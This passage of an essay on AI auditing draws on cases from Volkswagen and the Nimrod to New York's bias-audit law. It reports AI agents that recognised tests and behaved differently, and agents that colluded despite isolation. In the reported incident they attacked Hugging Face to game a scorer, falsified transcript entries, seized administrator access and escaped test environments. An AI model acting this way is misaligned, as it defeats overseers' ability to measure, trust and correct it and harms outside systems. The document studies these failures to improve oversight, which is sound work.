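- training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results;
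- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work.

METR stated that it had not verified these answers and had assumed they were true.

How much such an answer is worth depends on what the company would have written if the truth were unwelcome. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that training taught a model to hide its reasoning. If it didn't, the company will certainly answer no. If it did, the company might still answer no 20% of the time, through error or dishonesty. After a "no", the chance of a problem is

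(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.02, or 2%

But if the person answering never asked the training team, she might answer no 90% of the time even when there is a problem. The chance of a problem then falls only from 10% to about 9%, so her answer is very weak evidence even if she is honest.

The auditor should therefore ask who checked each answer and how. OpenAI's assurance that it knew of no contradictory evidence is only as reliable as its search for such evidence. Having a named person sign each answer helps because it gives that person a reason to look for such evidence, and gives an employee who knows the answer is false something specific to report. But a signed answer is no substitute for a training log, so an audit report should mark each statement as checked or taken on trust.

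### When the model recognises the test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test. The cars kept their pollution controls fully on during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory's instruments worked, but the fraud was discovered because researchers at West Virginia University had put portable instruments in the cars and driven them on ordinary roads.

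AI evaluators have a similar worry about evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently from how it would in normal use. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model mentioned it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations in an automated audit. The true share may be higher, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research was concerned that this awareness might help explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception. In June 2026, METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation, but METR gave no percentage.

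A model's ability to recognise tests could mislead an auditor. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of conversations when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 60% of tests, the auditor will measure 4% misbehaviour (0.4 × 10%). If the next version recognises 95% of tests, she will measure 0.5%. The new version will seem eight times safer, though it behaves no better with users.

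The comparison with Volkswagen has limits. Engineers wrote the car software to deceive, whereas a model may learn what tests look like without anyone intending it. Recognising a test also doesn't prove that the model would behave worse elsewhere. Some models may misbehave even when they know about the test. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had discussed at length how OpenAI would score them.

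METR drew some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. A pre-release test can't distinguish such a model from a safe one. NPR quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warning that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models think nobody is watching.

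Examining what models do in ordinary work is the equivalent of driving the car on a road. An auditor inside a company can read a random sample of its agents' records and compare the rate of misbehaviour with the rate in tests. If the two differ widely, she shouldn't trust the tests. The records may contain private data, and some harm may already have happened by the time she reads them. Even so, a test the model can recognise shouldn't be the only evidence of how it behaves.

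### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how scope, access and confidence work in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13, including which models took part, what reasoning led the agents to attack and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI chose the dates and added the last question, on whether the design of the test had contributed.

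Several important questions were out of scope, so the three did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. They could therefore explain the agents' actions much better than the company's failure to prevent them.

The original plan was for two days of work. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts (records of what individual agents did and reasoned), which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how typical the attackers were. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

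To test whether their transcripts were enough, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent in the transcripts. They estimated that those agents accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board, and that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of it. Any auditor who depends on records chosen by the company could run the same check.

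The investigators concluded that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved that way. The agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had reached their answers, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

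The table compares their access with what METR says a full investigation of such an incident needs, as reported by The Decoder.

| What METR says is needed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
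| Searches of the training data | None, since training was out of scope |

OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to the internal model too. That may well have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could test whether the model would repeat the behavior.

Wijk and colleagues also couldn't be certain that the records were intact. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot. By the time OpenAI copied the messages on July 20, agents had obtained administrator access to the computers that stored them. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages significantly, but couldn't rule it out.

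The investigators did most of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. It sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one summary didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. An AI analyst from a different developer would have been a useful check.

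OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except its general scope and terms. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings. I trust the account of what the agents did more because of these admissions, but they also show why a voluntary invitation is a weak basis for investigating a serious accident.

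### Checking the test itself

The Hugging Face attack began with a test of hacking ability, and other tests also went wrong this year. Charnock and colleagues describe, in footnotes to their September paper, how Anthropic's models got onto the internet through misconfigured test environments and broke into three organisations' systems. In August, one of Meta's models reportedly compromised another company's systems after a similar mistake. In both cases the developer had accidentally given the model a way out, whereas in the Hugging Face attack OpenAI's agents exploited a weakness in the environment meant to contain them.

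A faulty test environment can also spoil the result. A model with an unintended internet connection may find an answer online, and the evaluators may credit it with an ability it doesn't have. So someone should audit the test before anyone relies on it, preferably someone who didn't build it.

OpenAI had some warning. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to an internal system, and on July 4 their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the weakness that had given the agents this access, and cleared the system. It approved a restart on July 7. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages through the same system again, and three days later they attacked Hugging Face. The problem is easy to see in hindsight, but an independent reviewer might have asked whether the fix stopped agents from communicating as well as from gaining administrator access.

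Before a risky test, a reviewer could send a harmless signal from inside the environment to an outside address and confirm that it doesn't arrive. She should repeat this check whenever somebody changes the configuration. Nobody ran an equivalent check on the Gulfstream's throttle restriction. The reviewer could also check that a competent person can solve each task as intended, limit how many agents run at once and confirm that an alarm stops them.

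These checks won't catch everything. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The company also has to watch the test while it runs and have someone on duty who can end it.

### How long a result lasts

If the pump firm changes its buzzer supplier in May, the April audit no longer covers the alarm. AI developers may change a model's training, instructions, filters or tools every week. If each weekly change has a 3% chance of making an audit's conclusion wrong, the chance that the conclusion still holds is about 89% after four weeks and 45% after six months (0.97^26).

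Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions its conclusion depends on, such as the model version and the filters around it. The conclusion would lapse if any of these changed significantly. They suggest reviewing slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor smaller changes continuously. There is no agreed threshold for how large a change must be to count, so an auditor should write down the triggers before she starts. Otherwise the company can argue later that a change was too small to matter.

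Readers also need to know exactly what the auditor tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for families of models. Outside developers use dated versions, and the card doesn't specify which of them produced the safety scores, so an auditor repeating the tests couldn't be sure she had the right model. Printing the version's date would take OpenAI almost no effort.

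An audit can also forecast risk. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes. It then projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, assuming that progress didn't suddenly accelerate. This was below the level at which METR expected serious danger, so it judged the risk low for the next six months. In June 2026, its standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. The forecast appears to have held, although METR didn't consider the newer estimate robust. The method is useful because METR stated its assumption and limited its conclusion to a fixed period.

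### Should companies let auditors in?

Developers worry that auditors will learn their trade secrets. An auditor who works beside researchers for months will overhear things outside the scope of her audit, and she may later join a competitor. In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this risk. In American patent cases, experts may read a company's source code on the company's secured computers but can't take copies away. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. With strict enough rules, an auditor may be less of a risk than an employee who can move straight to a competitor.

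That is a good answer for the company, but secrecy still limits what everyone else can check. The Hugging Face investigators gave OpenAI more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish only 30 word for word. Readers have to trust the investigators' paraphrases of the rest.

Security is a more serious objection, because an attacker who steals an evaluator's password might be able to copy a model or remove its safeguards. This is partly an argument for having auditors work on site, on the company's own devices, rather than over the internet. Researchers have also tested secure computing systems that let an auditor run tests without seeing the model's files, and without the developer seeing the tests. According to Brundage and colleagues, they have so far done this only with small systems that nobody uses commercially.

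Companies may also fear what an audit will find. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company could face the same order. While audits remain voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes a legal risk that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk. They also mention clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. These would recreate the problem that trial registries were meant to solve, because companies could publish favorable audits and withdraw from unfavorable ones. If a developer insists on such a clause, the evaluator should at least be free to announce that an audit took place and the company ended it.

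The hardest objection to answer is that AI evaluation is still an immature science. Anka Reuel, who studies it at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to know whether results apply outside the test. Even well-known measurements are fragile. When METR removed seven faulty tasks from its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model's estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with new statistical models and criticises the method. An audit that relies on such numbers could give people false confidence.

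This is a good reason to be modest about what an audit proves, as a report that claims only AAL-1 already is, but a weaker reason to do without audits, because the company would then rely on the same immature tests with nobody outside to question them. METR publishes its data, so its critics could check its work. Mallen himself thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of goals that go far beyond those tasks.

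Auditors can do much of their work without measuring a model's abilities. They can find out whether a company tested the version it released, whether its monitoring covers every agent, and how long staff take to answer an alarm. METR found the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks with one person.

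## Telling a working audit from a formality

METR's three weeks at Anthropic produced findings that the company could use. Other audits produce little except a certificate, and the people who rely on them may never notice. The pump firm could hire an inspector every spring who reads its procedures and confirms that somebody signed every approval form, but never listens to an alarm. Hospitals would still find the certificate reassuring.

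### Why audits spread

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, asks why Britain suddenly had medical, teaching and environmental audits as well as financial ones. He traces their growth to political demands for accountability and control. The government was giving public bodies more freedom to run themselves but still wanted central control, and audits seemed to offer both.

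Audits also give comfort. Most people can't check a hospital themselves, so they are relieved to hear that somebody has, whatever the check involved. Power sees something similar in company accounts, where the public expects auditors to catch fraud and auditors promise much less. He argues that this gap suits both auditors and regulators, because auditors can charge fees that match the high expectations and regulators can appear to have companies under control.

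An audit also changes the organisation it examines. An inspector can't watch a year of teaching, so a school writes plans, keeps minutes and sets targets for her to read. She may examine the school's own system for checking its teachers without ever seeing a lesson.

An organisation's formal procedures can then become separated from what its members do, which sociologists call decoupling. Sometimes people record a step they skipped, as the surgical teams in Copenhagen did. In means-end decoupling, people follow the procedure faithfully, but it does little to achieve its purpose. The pump firm's spring inspection would be an example. Checking for false records would not expose it, because every record would be true.

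### Critics and second thoughts

Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, objects that Power applies the word "audit" to activities with little in common. Power had written that what audits "really" are matters less than how people use the idea. Maltby responds with examples including a personal trainer's audit of a client's muscles and a project in which Scottish schoolchildren audit their snacks. If the word covers those as well as the audit of a bank's accounts, we can learn very little about other kinds of audit from finding that one kind is a formality.

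She also thinks Power forgot the people who want better audits, such as employees and creditors who could have limited their losses if an auditor had warned them in time. Charities and unions regularly demand environmental audits that companies resist, which suggests that audits do more than comfort people. Even an audit that a company pays for can produce unwelcome results. In 1997 Ernst & Young audited a factory in Vietnam for Nike and reported that workers faced lethal dangers.

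Maltby also objects to the evidence. Power had encouraged researchers to look for the negative consequences of auditing, and people who look only for those will find them. Maltby cites a 2004 study by Hood and colleagues of public management in eight countries, which found that the role of audit had declined rather than grown dramatically. They thought Power's thesis looked like a textbook case of "selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the outcome in question.

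Power has accepted some of this criticism. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024), he responds to critics who said that he relied too much on Britain, selected his cases by their outcome and never explained how the effects he described persist. He attributes their persistence to the audit trail, the chain of records behind a reported figure, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019). People who produce these records every day come to treat them as facts, even when they know that the records distort the work, and then begin to keep similar records of other things.

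He also accepts that auditing can do some good. A value such as diversity or sustainability may have no effect on an organisation until somebody records it, though recording it can also distort it.

Maltby is right that a general theory can't show that any particular audit is empty. The Gujarat reform turned a largely fictional audit into a fairly honest one, so audits aren't inherently empty. But Power gives a good reason to be wary of feeling reassured, since a useless check can produce an equally comforting certificate.

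### The aircraft that was safe anyway

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. Leaking fuel had touched a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died.

The hazard had existed for decades, and the aircraft had a recent safety case that should have identified it. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of an inquiry for the British government, explains that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the safety case with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, they took nearly four years and spent more than £400,000, which on paper looks like a lot of scrutiny.

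Haddon-Cave found that the work had been ruined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a fleet with a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year would still have about a 55% chance of going 30 years without one (0.98^30). The past was also a poor guide because the aircraft were getting older and the air force was using them more heavily.

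If everyone already believes that an aircraft is safe, they tend to explain away each hazard. Haddon-Cave described the results in a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The team behind the Nimrod safety case had neither closed off nor properly reduced 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials still signed off the supposedly complete document during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their base had helped write it, and very few people there knew it existed.

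An auditor who checked only the process would have found a contract, a finished report and an independent adviser, but asking which risks were still open would have given her a reason to stop the approval. Haddon-Cave complained that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint years earlier at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

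Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but warns that they can become a "comfort blanket", a warning close to Power's view of audits. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would ask what could go wrong instead of arguing that the aircraft was safe. He also wanted them to be short, and wanted pilots and maintenance crews to play a major part in writing them.

Insiders can write the safety case and still leave room for independent review, because the two jobs need different people. Crews know where the fuel leaks, but an outsider may find it easier to challenge the argument. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whom Haddon-Cave cites, warns that many organisations have people who can write a safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it.

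The inquiry shows that scrutiny can have consequences. According to Defence Equipment & Support, part of the Ministry of Defence, it led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator. The regulator's manual for safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, includes a chapter on common pitfalls based partly on the Nimrod.

### New York's missing bias audits

The Nimrod at least had a safety case, though a poor one. In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use such software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor examine it every year. They must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants about the software.

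The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. If the software advances 60 of 120 men (50%) and 36 of 90 women (40%), the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

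For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the audits. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%).

This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers software only if it plays a large enough part in the decision. For example, it applies if the employer relies on a score alone or gives it more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer had to post one. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

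An employer also has a reason not to publish a bad audit. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit might help the person suing. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits they collected, 96% were above 0.8. The software may treat groups that evenly, but selective publication could produce the same result. If 40 of 100 audited employers had a low ratio and only two of those 40 published, 60 of the 62 published audits, or 97%, would show no low ratio. Some employers may instead have stopped using the software after a bad result, which would be a success for the law, but outsiders can't tell whether that happened.

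For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing 116 audits published up to November 2024. The city kept no publicly searchable central collection, and some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues had to make permanent copies so that anyone could compare one year's audits with the next.

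Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits lacked information about applicants' sex or race. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 100 women applied without stating their sex, and the software advanced only 30 of them. The true rate for women is 75 out of 200, or 37.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.75. They found that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8.

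Enforcement relied on complaints, but an applicant who sees no notice has little reason to suspect a violation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the responsible city agency and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the agency had found one possible breach, and that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 that the agency had missed.

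The Comptroller's review amounted to a back-check on the regulator and seems to have had some effect. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the agency committed to most of the recommendations. More inspections should help, but employers will still be able to avoid the law as long as they decide whether it applies to them.

### The rules for frontier developers

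Lawmakers are now writing audit rules for the most capable AI models. The European Union published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act, which it is meant to help them follow, binds them either way. The table compares the code's safety and security chapter with the New York law.

| Question | Local Law 144 | EU Code of Practice |
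|---|---|---|
| Who faces an audit? | Employers that accept that the law covers their software | Signatories with models powerful enough to pose what the EU calls systemic risk |
| Who does it? | An independent auditor whom the employer hires | The company, plus outside evaluators unless an exception applies |
| Against what standard? | Impact ratios, with no minimum | Limits on risk that the company sets in its own safety framework |
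| Who sees the result? | Anyone who can find the summary on the employer's website | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| What follows? | Fines for failing to publish, but no penalty under this law for a bad ratio | The AI Office can demand changes and fine a company that breaches the AI Act |

Under the code, a company can skip outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. These exceptions could cover most cases, but a company that uses one has to justify it in its report to the AI Office. Officials can then check that reason, whereas the researchers in New York found only that a page was missing, with no reason given.

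The standard is the weak point, because a company that sets its own limits can set them too loosely and then pass an accurate audit. The AI Office can challenge those limits, but the value of that check depends largely on whether its staff have the time and knowledge to do so.

California has started by regulating auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. The registry should make evaluators easier to find, but it doesn't require developers to let them in. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend, in November, whether to require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers and whether to define an adequate AI audit.

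The federal government has relied on promises so far. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would legally require testing. Republican Jay Obernolte supports it, and Democrat Ted Lieu called in September for a committee vote.

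### Do mandates produce the bare minimum?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Jefferson Public Radio that a legal requirement can make audits worse. He and his colleagues concluded that organisations that do an assessment only to satisfy the law are more likely to do the minimum. Assessors may also find it harder to get the cooperation they need to change anything important, because staff want the assessment to be over.

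California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both of the state's new laws, worries more about voluntary testing. A developer can test its models mainly to reassure the public, without really wanting to find problems, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

Haddon-Cave's Nimrod review found that people wrote military safety cases mainly to comply, which gives O'Shaughnessy some support. New York's experience is harder to interpret, because a stricter law might have produced better audits. Many employers did less than the legal minimum or decided that the law required nothing of them, and those who published a bad ratio had complied in full.

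The best evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat. The law required every plant in the experiment to have an audit, including those with unreliable reports, so the mandate can't explain why the reformed audits were so much more accurate.

Minimal compliance is also less worrying if the minimum is demanding. If the law required the pump firm to disconnect an alarm and show that its test rig detected the fault, hospitals would learn something even if the firm did only that, and did it reluctantly. Voluntary audits may go deeper because the company wants to learn from them, but a careless company can decline them. The law should probably require a few checks that are hard to fake and let evaluators and companies agree on the rest. Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work,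 which would also make it harder to get away with doing very little.

### What to look for

The most useful evidence to ask for is a decision that an audit changed. The pump firm's quality director might point to a shipment she held in April, or a buzzer supplier she dropped. If she can't name one from the past five years, either the pumps are excellent or the audit is weak, and planting a few faults would help to show which. A long list of changes isn't enough, because an auditor who wants to look busy can fill it with trivial corrections, such as missing dates on forms.

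Another check is to ask the people who do the work what the auditor asked them. At the Nimrod's base, most would have said they had never heard of the safety case. A technician who remembers an awkward question about the rig is better evidence of a working audit than a signature, though a good audit of computer records might not involve technicians.

An audit report should show how the audit could have gone badly for the company, and what happened to anything it left unresolved. Each open risk needs a person responsible, a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Readers should also be able to find last year's report and check whether it listed the same risk.

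METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about automated research does quite well on these points. METR looked for weaknesses in the staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 instead of just confirming that Anthropic had done one. It also compared Anthropic's conclusion with evidence from outside the company and told readers what it hadn't seen.

METR's review relied partly on evidence from months of public use, so it came too late to stop the release. It could still affect the next decision, and readers can check whether it did by looking at Anthropic's next staff survey. If Anthropic offers more precise answer options and sets a pass mark before anyone replies, the review will probably have done some good.
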